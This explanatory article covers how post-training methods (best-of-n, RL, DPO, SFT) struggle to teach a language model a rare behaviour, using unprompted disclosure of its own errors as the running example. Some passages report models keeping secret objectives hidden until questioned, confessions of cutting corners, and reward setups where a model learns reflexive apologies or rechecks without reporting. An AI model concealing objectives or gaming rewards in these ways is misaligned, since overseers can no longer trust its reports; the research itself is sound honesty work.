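# How to train a language model to do something it never does on its own

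## Why methods that compare good and bad samples need the behavior to occur

A language model gains most of its abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then shape how it answers people in a second stage called post-training. In much of post-training, they collect several answers, separate the better from the worse, and adjust the model toward the better ones. Alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as their developers and users intend, use the same methods to encourage honesty or caution.

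These methods run into trouble when the model almost never does what the developer wants. They need a contrast, which is a pair or set of samples that differ in whether the wanted behavior is present. Suppose the developer wants a model to volunteer that it made an error earlier in a conversation, but only one of 10,000 answers given in such conversations mentions the error. This hypothetical 0.01% is the model's base rate, meaning how often it shows the behavior in ordinary use, before any intervention. At this base rate, hardly any of the model's own answers disclose the error, so they provide few contrasts.

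### Where each method gets its good sample

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest, without changing the model. Rejection sampling, a related method, also trains the model on the responses it keeps. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the usual number of responses at 10 to 30 or more per prompt. With 30 responses and the base rate above, about three prompts in 1,000 would yield a disclosure. For the other prompts, the developer would train the model on the highest-scoring of 30 responses, none of which contains a disclosure.

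Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's own sampled responses more likely when they score well. In a widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt several times, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the update favors the right answers over the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the strength of this update scales with how much the marks in a group vary. The update is strongest when the marks are evenly split and zero when they are all the same, in which case they call the group silent. In the running example, if the reward depended only on disclosure and each group held eight answers, about 9,992 of every 10,000 groups would be silent. *DAPO* (2025) describes a large open-source RL system that discards silent groups and keeps sampling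 until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but in the running example the system would have to generate about 10,000 answers for every group it kept.

Preference learning uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. A developer can train a reward model on the pairs and use it to score samples during RL, or use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train on the pairs without a separate reward model. Often both responses are on-policy, meaning the model being trained generated them. If neither mentions the error, the person comparing them will choose based on clarity or tone, and the pair will provide no information about disclosure.

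Preference pairs can also be off-policy, with responses that come from a source other than the model being trained. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. A disclosure could also come from another source. However, methods like DPO widen the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected responses, and often both become less probable, with the rejected one falling faster. A model could therefore learn to rank disclosure above silence and still almost never disclose.

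A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to shift its behavior. They usually obtain it by comparing the model's activations on samples that show the behavior with those on samples that don't. Collecting a hundred natural disclosures for this comparison would take about a million answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses, so it needs no bad samples, but somebody has to produce the good ones.

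### What "never does it" can mean

A model may readily admit its errors when asked but not mention them otherwise. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied a real counterpart of the running example in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "name a politician who was born in New York City" and kept the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately about, say, the politician's birthplace, so the model had the knowledge it needed to correct itself. When the models continued after a wrong answer, they took it back in only 1.5% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Even the lowest rate is 150 times that of the running example.

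If a model shows the behavior when prompted, the obvious remedy is to prompt for it and then train the model to behave the same way without the prompt. This method is called context distillation.

Asking may also fail because the model has the component skills but does not combine them. Volunteering an error involves checking the earlier work, using the evidence of failure, reaching a point where a report would fit, and completing the admission. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that a model can do some of these steps but not others, and that the weak step differs between tasks. In their grid puzzles, models rarely checked their work properly or concluded that they had failed until the researchers added examples of checking to the training data.

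*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) gives a cleaner example. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. It never sampled a correct path, and RL did not improve it. Three methods meant to help in such conditions, through finer credit for individual steps, rewards for progress, or more varied answers, also had no success. The model learned to solve the large graphs with the same plain RL algorithm when half the training graphs were smaller, with five branches of five nodes. Two other kinds of easier graph did not help with the original problem. Graphs with two branches led the model to explore only two branches, and graphs with very short branches led it to rely on simple lookup.

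Another remedy, when a model has the necessary skills but doesn't combine them, is to reward the parts. A sparse reward is given only for full success, while a dense reward also gives partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model never solved in repeated attempts. The researchers first rewarded each attempt by the share of tests it passed. Full success stayed below 1%, but that was enough for them to switch to a sparse reward. The model then eventually solved nearly all the tasks. For disclosure, partial credit might go to an answer that rechecks the earlier work, even if it doesn't include an admission.

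A model may also be unable to tell its correct work from its incorrect work. Rewarding admissions will then produce apologies that have little to do with errors. Such a model first needs to learn error detection, from further training in the subject or from a stronger model's worked examples, or it needs a tool that checks its work. A developer can look for this problem by asking the model about both correct and incorrect work and counting the false admissions. In Yang and Jia's tests, 77% to 99% of the answers that the models took back were wrong.

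A developer cannot tell from a model's silence alone which of these situations applies. Feng and colleagues found that models trained on an arithmetic game nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but differed widely in how often they then reported failure. The finding still did not show whether a silent model had missed its error or had detected it without reporting it.

### Zero observations and a rate of zero

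Suppose a tester reads 10,000 answers and finds no disclosure. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For 10,000 answers the bound is 0.03%, three times the rate in the running example. A model that discloses on average once in 10,000 answers would produce no disclosures in such a test 37% of the time.

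Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because a study detected no side effects. It advises asking how many patients the researchers followed and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

A measured rate of zero leaves room for a higher true rate when the sample is smaller. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, report that an 8-billion-parameter model produced a particular film quotation in 0.00% of 10,000 samples. They also report 0.00%, from 128 samples, for another model that they had deliberately trained away from the answer to a mathematics problem. The upper bound on the true rate is 0.03% for the first model and about 2.3% for the second.

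The rule also assumes independent samples from the prompts that matter. Asking a model ten times about each of 20 conversations gives 200 answers, and the bound would be 1.5% if they were independent. If the answers hardly vary within a conversation, the effective sample size is closer to 20, and the bound is about 14%.

Detection can matter as much as sampling. Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model eight times with a prompt that asked it to report failures. Their deliberately conservative automatic detector put the resulting models' disclosure rates between 6% and 63%. After calibration against blind reading of the outputs, the rates were between 17% and 100%. A strict detector may therefore find no disclosures only because the model phrased its admission in an unexpected way.

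Counting occurrences in samples is not a useful way to estimate the probability of a very rare behavior. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the observed rate is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as already out of reach for plain sampling. In a training run, a million sampled answers would contain about a hundred disclosures for RL to reinforce if the rate were one in 10,000, but almost certainly none if it were one in ten billion.

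### Four sources for the missing sample

The easiest way to get samples of the behavior is to prompt the model for it. The developer instructs the model to check its earlier work and report any errors, collects the answers, and removes the instruction before training on them. The model's answers with and without the instruction also provide the good and bad samples to compare.

If prompting fails or produces stilted admissions, the developer can use synthetic demonstrations, which are machine-written conversations or reasoning traces that show the wanted behavior. Here, they would show an assistant noticing its own mistake and raising it. Another option is synthetic document training, which uses articles or stories that describe the behavior, such as an article about an assistant known for admitting its mistakes. These documents don't show the model a disclosure in the form it should produce,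 so the developer is relying on the model to learn the behavior from a description.

The remaining source is a related behavior that is easier to obtain. Training on it may transfer, meaning that it also changes the target behavior. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The assistant gave a false answer in half of them, and in all of them it answered truthfully when the user asked whether its previous response was true. The researchers then gave the model secret objectives in much longer tasks, told it to keep them confidential, and questioned it. The original model never admitted to having a secret objective, while the fine-tuned model did so almost every time. When the fine-tuned model had no secret objective, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. However, the model made these admissions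 under questioning, and the running example requires a behavior that occurs unprompted.

Steering vectors can also be built from related material. Yang and Jia built theirs from correct and incorrect answers to trivia questions, none of which included a retraction. Pushing the models toward the "incorrect" side made them retract more than 70% of their answers, though this figure includes both correct and wrong answers.

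A model that has been taught a behavior may lose it during later training. Feng and colleagues used SFT to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to report its failures, which it then did about 68% of the time. They followed this with 20 runs of RL that rewarded only correct solutions, and the final reporting rates ranged from 26% to 90%. In separate experiments with code, directly rewarding reports could restore the behavior while the model still sometimes reported failures, but not after reports had disappeared from its samples. A developer who plans to teach a behavior first and reinforce it later therefore has to check that the model still shows it when reinforcement begins.

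### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can establish when a method must fail, whatever the model. The central concept is coverage, which is how much probability a model already gives to good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Coverage Principle* that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. For RL, they write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". However, a developer can't learn from a theorem how much coverage a particular model has of a particular behavior.

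Controlled experiments can show that the base rate itself affects the result of RL, because the researchers set that rate. Clay and colleagues trained copies of the same models to produce their film quotation more or less often, then applied identical RL to each copy. But the task is artificial. Reciting a fixed sentence involves none of the judgment that admitting an error does, and success is far easier to score.

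Studies that measure a behavior before and after training, such as that of Li and colleagues, come closer to what alignment researchers care about. They can show that a training recipe changed the behavior, and sometimes that its rate rose from zero. Without comparison runs, they can't show which ingredient caused the change or whether a plain prompt would have worked as well. Many also start from behavior that was merely uncommon, so the starting rate is the first thing to check.

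Reports from AI companies cover models and training runs that few outsiders could reproduce. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession, a self-report on whether it cut corners or broke its instructions, and states that the confessions are very likely to be accurate. This is good evidence that a capable model can be trained to report on itself. Evidence from production models is harder to interpret, because a company usually changes many things between releases and seldom trains a second copy with a single ingredient left out.

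## What the mathematics says about rare behaviors

In the running example, the base rate p is 0.0001, or one disclosure in 10,000 answers. We can use p to calculate how much sampling each method needs and how far the method can raise the rate. We start with the simplest case: a single prompt, independent answers, and a scorer that recognizes every disclosure.

### Best-of-n sampling

If each answer has probability p of including a disclosure, the chance that n independent answers include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 6,930 answers to bring this chance to 50% and about 29,960 to bring it to 95%. For small p, both numbers are roughly proportional to 1/p, so a behavior ten times rarer takes about ten times as many answers.

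Selection can also change the output in other ways. Researchers measure the overall change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. For each answer the new procedure gives, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average the results. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept most of its original abilities.

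Papers on best-of-n commonly gave its KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for other measures of divergence. With 6,930 answers, the KL bound is 7.8 nats.

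The least divergence with which any method can raise the rate from p to q is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For q = 50%, the minimum is 3.9 nats. Best-of-n achieves it if the score depends only on whether an answer discloses and the developer breaks ties at random, because the relative probabilities then stay the same among answers that disclose and among those that don't.

The true divergence is close to the upper bound when the score ranks every answer differently and each answer is very improbable. This could happen with a scorer that also rewards clarity and tone. Of the 7.8 nats, 3.9 would then come from selecting for disclosure and the rest from selecting for clarity and tone. In other cases the bound is far too high. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds 0.7 nats, but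 the bound grows without limit as n increases.

### Reinforcement learning

The simplest policy, or rule for choosing answers, has one parameter θ and discloses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If a disclosure earns a reward of 1 and silence earns 0, the expected reward is p. RL changes θ in proportion to the gradient, which is the slope of expected reward with respect to θ:

dp/dθ = e^(−θ)/(1 + e^(−θ))² = p(1 − p).

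The gradient is 0.25 when the model discloses half the time. At the base rate of the running example it is about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller.

Because of the slow start, raising disclosure from one in 10,000 to 50% takes about 10,017 units of time, and half of that time goes to reaching two in 10,000. (One unit corresponds to one step at a learning rate of 1.) Since θ rises at the rate p(1 − p), and each small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, p rises at the rate p²(1 − p)². Therefore 1/p falls at the rate (1 − p)², which is never more than 1, so bringing 1/p down from 10,000 to 2 must take at least 9,998 units.

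SFT on a disclosure is much faster than RL because it raises log p instead of p, and the slope of log p is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the behavior is rare. With SFT, the same one-parameter policy would reach 50% after about 10 units of time. RL is slower because it weights each answer by how often the model gives it, whereas in SFT the developer supplies the answer.

These times apply when the developer knows the exact gradient. In practice RL estimates it from samples, and a group of 16 answers contains a disclosure with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 1 in 625. A batch of 500 such groups would contain no disclosure 45% of the time. GRPO usually divides the scores in a group by their standard deviation, which makes the update from a group with a single disclosure about four times larger. But dividing doesn't make such groups more common, so the expected training time still grows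 in proportion to 1/p.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any model that produces its probabilities with a softmax, the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation of that prompt's reward approaches zero, even when the average reward is poor. In the running example, this standard deviation is 0.01. Adam, the standard optimizer, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with almost no variation in reward still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts.

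The researchers also looked for the problem in practice. In three of seven text-generation datasets, a pretrained model's rewards were low and barely varied on many prompts, and RL did little to raise them. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding variety were not enough to fix this. A short round of SFT worked better. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. However, the researchers measured variation in reward, which can be low either because good answers are rare or because all the answers are similarly mediocre.

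### Competition from more common answers

The model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The research group Geodesic shows that the RL update changes each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward.

Suppose that a disclosure earns a reward of 1, and that a vague warning such as "please double-check this" earns 0.5 and appears in 10% of answers. All other answers earn nothing. The average reward is 0.05. The disclosure has about twice the advantage of the warning, but the warning is 1,000 times as common, so the warning's logit rises about 470 times as fast. The model will first learn to give vague warnings. Once nearly every answer contains one, a disclosure has an advantage of only 0.5.

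*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a numerical example with three actions. When the policy started at 5% on the best action, 1% on the second best and 94% on the worst, it came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, so that the best action started at 1%, the policy first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to escape. Learning can be even slower in problems that involve a series of decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyzes one in which the logit of the best action keeps falling during the first stage of training.

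Training also makes a rare behavior less likely relative to a common one that earns the same reward. Geodesic proves that if two answers are equally good and a worse one exists, exact-gradient training steadily increases the ratio of the more common good answer to the rarer one. If the scorer gives the same reward to an admission based on checking and a reflexive apology, and apologies are more common at the start, RL will favor apologies.

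### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to the original, so that RL maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. A larger β holds the model closer. In the running example, if the trained model discloses at rate q, the quantity to maximize is

q − β [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

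q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × e^(1/β).

A reward of 1 therefore multiplies the odds of disclosure by e^(1/β). When β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which raises odds of 1 in 10,000 to about 2.2 to 1. The model at this optimum discloses in 69% of its answers. Doubling β to 0.2 cuts the factor to 148 and the rate of disclosure to 1.5%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A response whose prior probability is exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.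 The softmax function never produces an exact zero, but a developer can create one by blocking the least likely words during sampling.

Training may not find the optimal policy for a given reward and penalty. If a behavior has a base rate of one in a billion and β is 0.04, the optimal policy shows it 98.6% of the time, because the reward multiplies the behavior's odds by e^25, or about 72 billion. Yet a run that samples a million answers has only a 0.1% chance of producing the behavior even once. The penalty doesn't help training find it, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the start and later pulls the model back toward the original.

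The table compares these quantities at five base rates.

| Base rate | Answers for a 50% chance of a hit | Groups of 16 with a hit | RL time to reach 50%, exact gradient, no penalty | Rate at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 4 in 5 | 13 | 99.96% |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 1 in 7 | 108 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 1 in 63 | 1,013 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 1 in 625 | 10,017 | 69% |
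| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 1 in 62,500 | about 1,000,000 | 2% |

### Direct preference optimization

DPO starts from the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula so that the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. They then use a standard model of human choice, in which the chance that a person prefers one response depends on the difference between the two rewards. The constant cancels, leaving a loss that a developer can compute directly from a pair:

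loss = −log σ(β [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

To compute this loss, the developer only needs the probability that the model assigns to a given text, so the pairs can be off-policy. At the start, the size of the update doesn't depend on the base rate, because both logarithms are zero and the gradient is β/2 times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For the one-parameter policy with β = 0.1, the slope is 0.05 whether disclosure starts at one in ten or one in a billion. If disclosure starts at one in 10,000, that slope is 500 times the slope under RL.

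In the one-parameter policy, the only alternative to silence is disclosure, so lowering the probability of one raises that of the other. A real model can give many other answers, and the probability can move to those instead. If training makes a disclosure ten times less likely and the rejected answer 10,000 times less likely, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41, even though the model discloses even less often than before.

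### Why the chosen response can become less likely

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes part of this to the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of one answer, the softmax function raises the logit of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. The most common of these gains the most, so the rare ones become less likely relative to it.

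Suppose a model gives one stock answer 90% of the time, a rejected answer 0.1% of the time, a disclosure 0.01% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A single downward step on the rejected answer, at a learning rate of 1, raises the stock answer to 95% and cuts disclosure to 0.004%, even though the step did not target disclosure. If the model stored a separate logit for each complete answer, the upward step on the chosen answer would cancel this side effect. In a neural network, the two steps work through shared parameters and different sequences of words, so their side effects need not cancel.

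The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common with off-policy pairs. Ren and Sutherland studied it in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using two standard preference datasets. During DPO, nearly every response they tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the text made up of the model's most likely next words rose from −113 to −63. They did not select the chosen responses for showing a rare behavior, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how strong it would be for a behavior like disclosure.

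Their remedy was to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, which makes the rejected ones likely enough to push down safely. After four further passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained the ordinary way in 69% of comparisons, and Claude in 60%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same effect to explain why on-policy pairs often work better, since a rejected answer that the model generated itself is usually likely under that model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimizer to dampen the directions in which the squeezing grows fastest.

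On-policy pairs can fail too, because training on them can lower the probability of the chosen response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

A toy version of their theory shows how this can happen. In it, the model represents these words on a scale from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the difference, −1 − (−2) = +1. Each word's logit then changes by its position times this movement. "Never" loses 2 and "No" loses 1, so the gap between them widens, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains 1. The more alike the chosen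 and rejected responses are, the less of the movement goes toward making the chosen one more likely.

The same thing happened when researchers trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO on its own responses and 33.4% after. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representation increased refusals instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less. Because the model already refused often, the experiment shows that DPO can damage an existing behavior, but not how well it can create a new one.

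For disclosure, these findings favor pairs in which the chosen response is a disclosure from another source and the rejected response is an answer without the disclosure that the model often gives. The two responses then differ in whether they disclose, and the rejected one is already likely. Two differently worded disclosures would make a worse pair. Adding an SFT term would guard against displacement because it directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

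### The coverage principle

Chen and colleagues generalize the calculation for best-of-n to many prompts and many good responses. They start with a target policy that performs the task well. For each of its responses, they divide the response's probability under the target by its probability under the model. The coverage profile at N is the share of the target's responses for which this ratio is at least N, so a low value means good coverage.

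In the running example, the target could be only those of the model's own answers that are disclosures. Each disclosure would then be 10,000 times as likely under the target as under the model. The coverage profile would therefore be 100% for every N up to 10,000 and zero above that.

The theorem gives an upper and a lower bound on the shortfall of best-of-n, which is how far its expected reward falls below the target's. If the profile at M is at most 50%, then with at least 2M log(1/ε) samples the shortfall is at most the profile at M plus ε. Taking M just above 10,000 and ε = 5% gives about 59,900 samples, twice the number from the direct calculation. For any number of samples n, there is also some reward for which the shortfall is at least half of the profile at 2n. With 5,000 samples, this lower bound is 50%, and the actual shortfall in the running example is 61%.

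These results assume that samples are independent and that the selection score equals the true reward. The guarantee would fail if the scorer sometimes scored an apology as a disclosure, because the search would turn up many more apologies than disclosures. The second half also holds only for the worst-case reward. A developer whose reward accepts other kinds of answers may do well despite poor coverage of one target.

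Chen and colleagues also show that learning to predict text tends to produce good coverage, provided that the training text contains good responses often enough and some setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the distribution of that text. They illustrate how coverage can fail with a model that estimates only the probability of one event. If the event occurs in one document out of 10,000 and the model trains on 5,000 documents, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains it, in which case the best fit to the data is a probability of zero.

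For RL, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a comparable result for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the final layer and the internal features stay fixed. Each prompt has one correct response, which some setting of the final layer clearly separates from the alternatives. If the original model gives the correct response with probability α, a variant of RL can raise this to 1 − ε with a number of scored samples that grows roughly as 1/α + 1/ε. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. With α at one in 10,000 and ε at 5%, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 20, so finding the behavior takes far more samples than perfecting it.

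The average base rate can hide large differences between prompts. A rate of one in 10,000 might mean that 1% of the prompts have a rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of zero. Best-of-n with 300 samples would then find a disclosure for 95% of the prompts in the first group, but no number of samples would find one for the rest. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that the error remaining after RL depends on how the original probabilities are spread across prompts. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the response for prompts on which the model does no better than random guessing.

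Rewarding each step avoids this growth. Suppose that a disclosure requires four steps, and that the model takes each one 10% of the time after completing those before it. The full disclosure then has a base rate of 0.1⁴, so a developer who rewards only the full disclosure needs about 10,000 samples on average to get the first reward. If a checker confirms each step before the model continues, each step takes about 10 attempts on average, or 40 in all. The hard part is building a checker that can judge an incomplete disclosure.

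### How training on one prompt affects another

Training a model on one prompt also changes its answers to others, because all prompts share the model's parameters. This can make training much easier, but the calculations for a single prompt leave it out. Ren and Sutherland express the change in a response's log-probability on a second prompt as a product of three factors: the model's current probabilities on that prompt, the push from the training example, and a measure of how similarly the model processes the two prompts. When the similarity is high, training on the first prompt can make a behavior more common on the second, even if the model has never produced it there.

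Suppose the model discloses arithmetic errors 10% of the time and coding errors 0.01% of the time, and that a single parameter shifts both logits by the same amount. RL on arithmetic alone soon raises the first rate to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81. The odds for coding errors rise by the same factor, taking the rate to 0.8%. About one in 8 groups of 16 coding answers now contains a disclosure, instead of one in 625, and RL on coding becomes practical. This may partly explain why smaller graphs helped Prakash and Buvanesh's model solve large ones.

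Because real prompts share parameters, training on one can affect unrelated ones. Ren and Sutherland found that SFT on the answer to one question also made that answer more likely in response to unrelated questions, and they suggest this causes some of the false statements models make. Sharing parameters also doesn't always help a model learn rare behaviors. In a simulation by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, all prompts used the same weights, yet prompts with an initial success probability near zero stayed there when RL rewarded only complete answers, and improved when it rewarded each step.

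*Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds that RL works well under two conditions: the model's success rate gives informative samples, and training on one example influences how the model does on others. A developer can estimate the success rate by sampling. But the formulas for best-of-n, KL penalties and coverage can't be used to predict how much training on arithmetic errors would affect coding errors in a large model, so the developer has to run experiments to find out.

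## Experiments that set the base rate in advance

If RL works on one model and fails on another, the reason might be the base rate or any other difference between the models. Clay and colleagues avoided this problem by making two altered copies of each of four open models, with different base rates. They used SFT to make the first copy more likely to produce a target sentence, a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. One in five training examples was the quotation, and the rest were other film lines. They trained the second copy to make the quotation less likely. They then ran the same RL on both copies and on the unmodified model.

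The researchers tried two rewards. The sparse reward gave credit only to answers that contained the exact quotation, and deducted for extra text. The dense reward gave more credit to answers with a smaller edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn an answer into the quotation.

They also ran the experiment on a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. An attempt received the sparse reward only if it gave that answer. For the dense reward, a second model with 32 billion parameters checked each attempt for five steps of the solution and gave partial credit for each step it found.

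| Target | Model | Before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Qwen3-8B, raised | 42.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Quotation | Qwen2-1.5B, raised | 7.96% | 92.5% | over 90% |
| Quotation | Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quotation | Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation | Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
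| Quotation | Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AIME answer | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| AIME answer | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME answer | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The two versions of Qwen2-1.5B show the effect of the base rate most clearly. With the same sparse reward, the copy that started at 8% learned the quotation almost perfectly, while the unmodified model, which started at 0.31%, barely improved. None of the four suppressed copies learned the quotation with either reward. Suppression may have damaged these copies in other ways, but the unmodified Qwen3-8B, which also started at 0.00%, failed too.

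The base rate alone doesn't determine the result. With a sparse reward, Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to nearly 100% on the quotation, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% to only 10% on the AIME problem.

Training may also have been too short for the smaller models to learn the quotation. Qwen2-7B took about 40 steps to start improving. If this delay grows in proportion to 1/p, as in the calculation for exact gradients, it would last about 290 steps for a model that started at 0.48% and about 450 for one that started at 0.31%.

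### Whether dense reward can start from nothing

Clay and colleagues' experiments show that partial credit can greatly speed up the learning of an uncommon behavior. Their dense reward succeeded twice, from starting rates of 0.48% and 3.92%, at which a few hundred samples would usually contain a complete success. Where they had seen no successes beforehand, the dense reward produced none either. These results don't support their conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach "new behaviors with vanishing support in the base model".

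The suppressed AIME model shows how partial credit can run out. The credits for the five steps add up to 0.6. An attempt also earned 0.6 for the answer 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice. During training, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, the most it could earn without the right answer. To earn more, it had to produce 117, the answer it had been trained away from. Training a model to disclose could run into the same problem. If a developer gave partial credit for rechecking, the model might learn to recheck all its work and still not report what it found.

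Edit distance has a different weakness. The quotation is 68 characters long, so an answer that leaves off the last word still gets about 94% of the reward. This may be why, in the copy of Qwen3-1.7B with the raised rate, the dense reward produced fewer exact matches than the sparse one.

*RL Grokking Recipe* has better evidence that a model can learn from a success rate of zero. To solve each of its puzzles, the model must write a small program, in a language the researchers invented, that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. Before training, the model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If those 12,800 attempts were independent, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. The researchers first gave partial credit to programs that passed some of the tests, but this stopped helping after about 100 training steps. They then rewarded only programs that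 passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Even this method failed on a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little and then leveled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

### A task that every method failed

Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately chose a task that their model never solved before training. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, and the model has to give the path from the center to a named endpoint. All four RL methods they tested taught the model the task on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where it succeeded about 20% of the time before training, but all four failed on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, where it had never succeeded.

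Plain RL failed for the usual reason that no group of answers provided a training signal. The other three methods are meant to extract more information from the samples.

VinePPO estimates which steps of an answer helped. After each step, it has the model finish the answer three times and records how often it succeeds. A step receives credit if the success rate is higher after it than before it. On the large graphs, no attempt succeeded from any point, so every step received zero credit.

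Progress Rewards does the same with a second model, called a prover, that finishes the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve 65% and 85% of the large graphs. At least half of the steps then earned nonzero credit, but the model still solved no large graphs, and its answers often collapsed into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training. A step that helps a capable prover may not help a model that can't continue from it.

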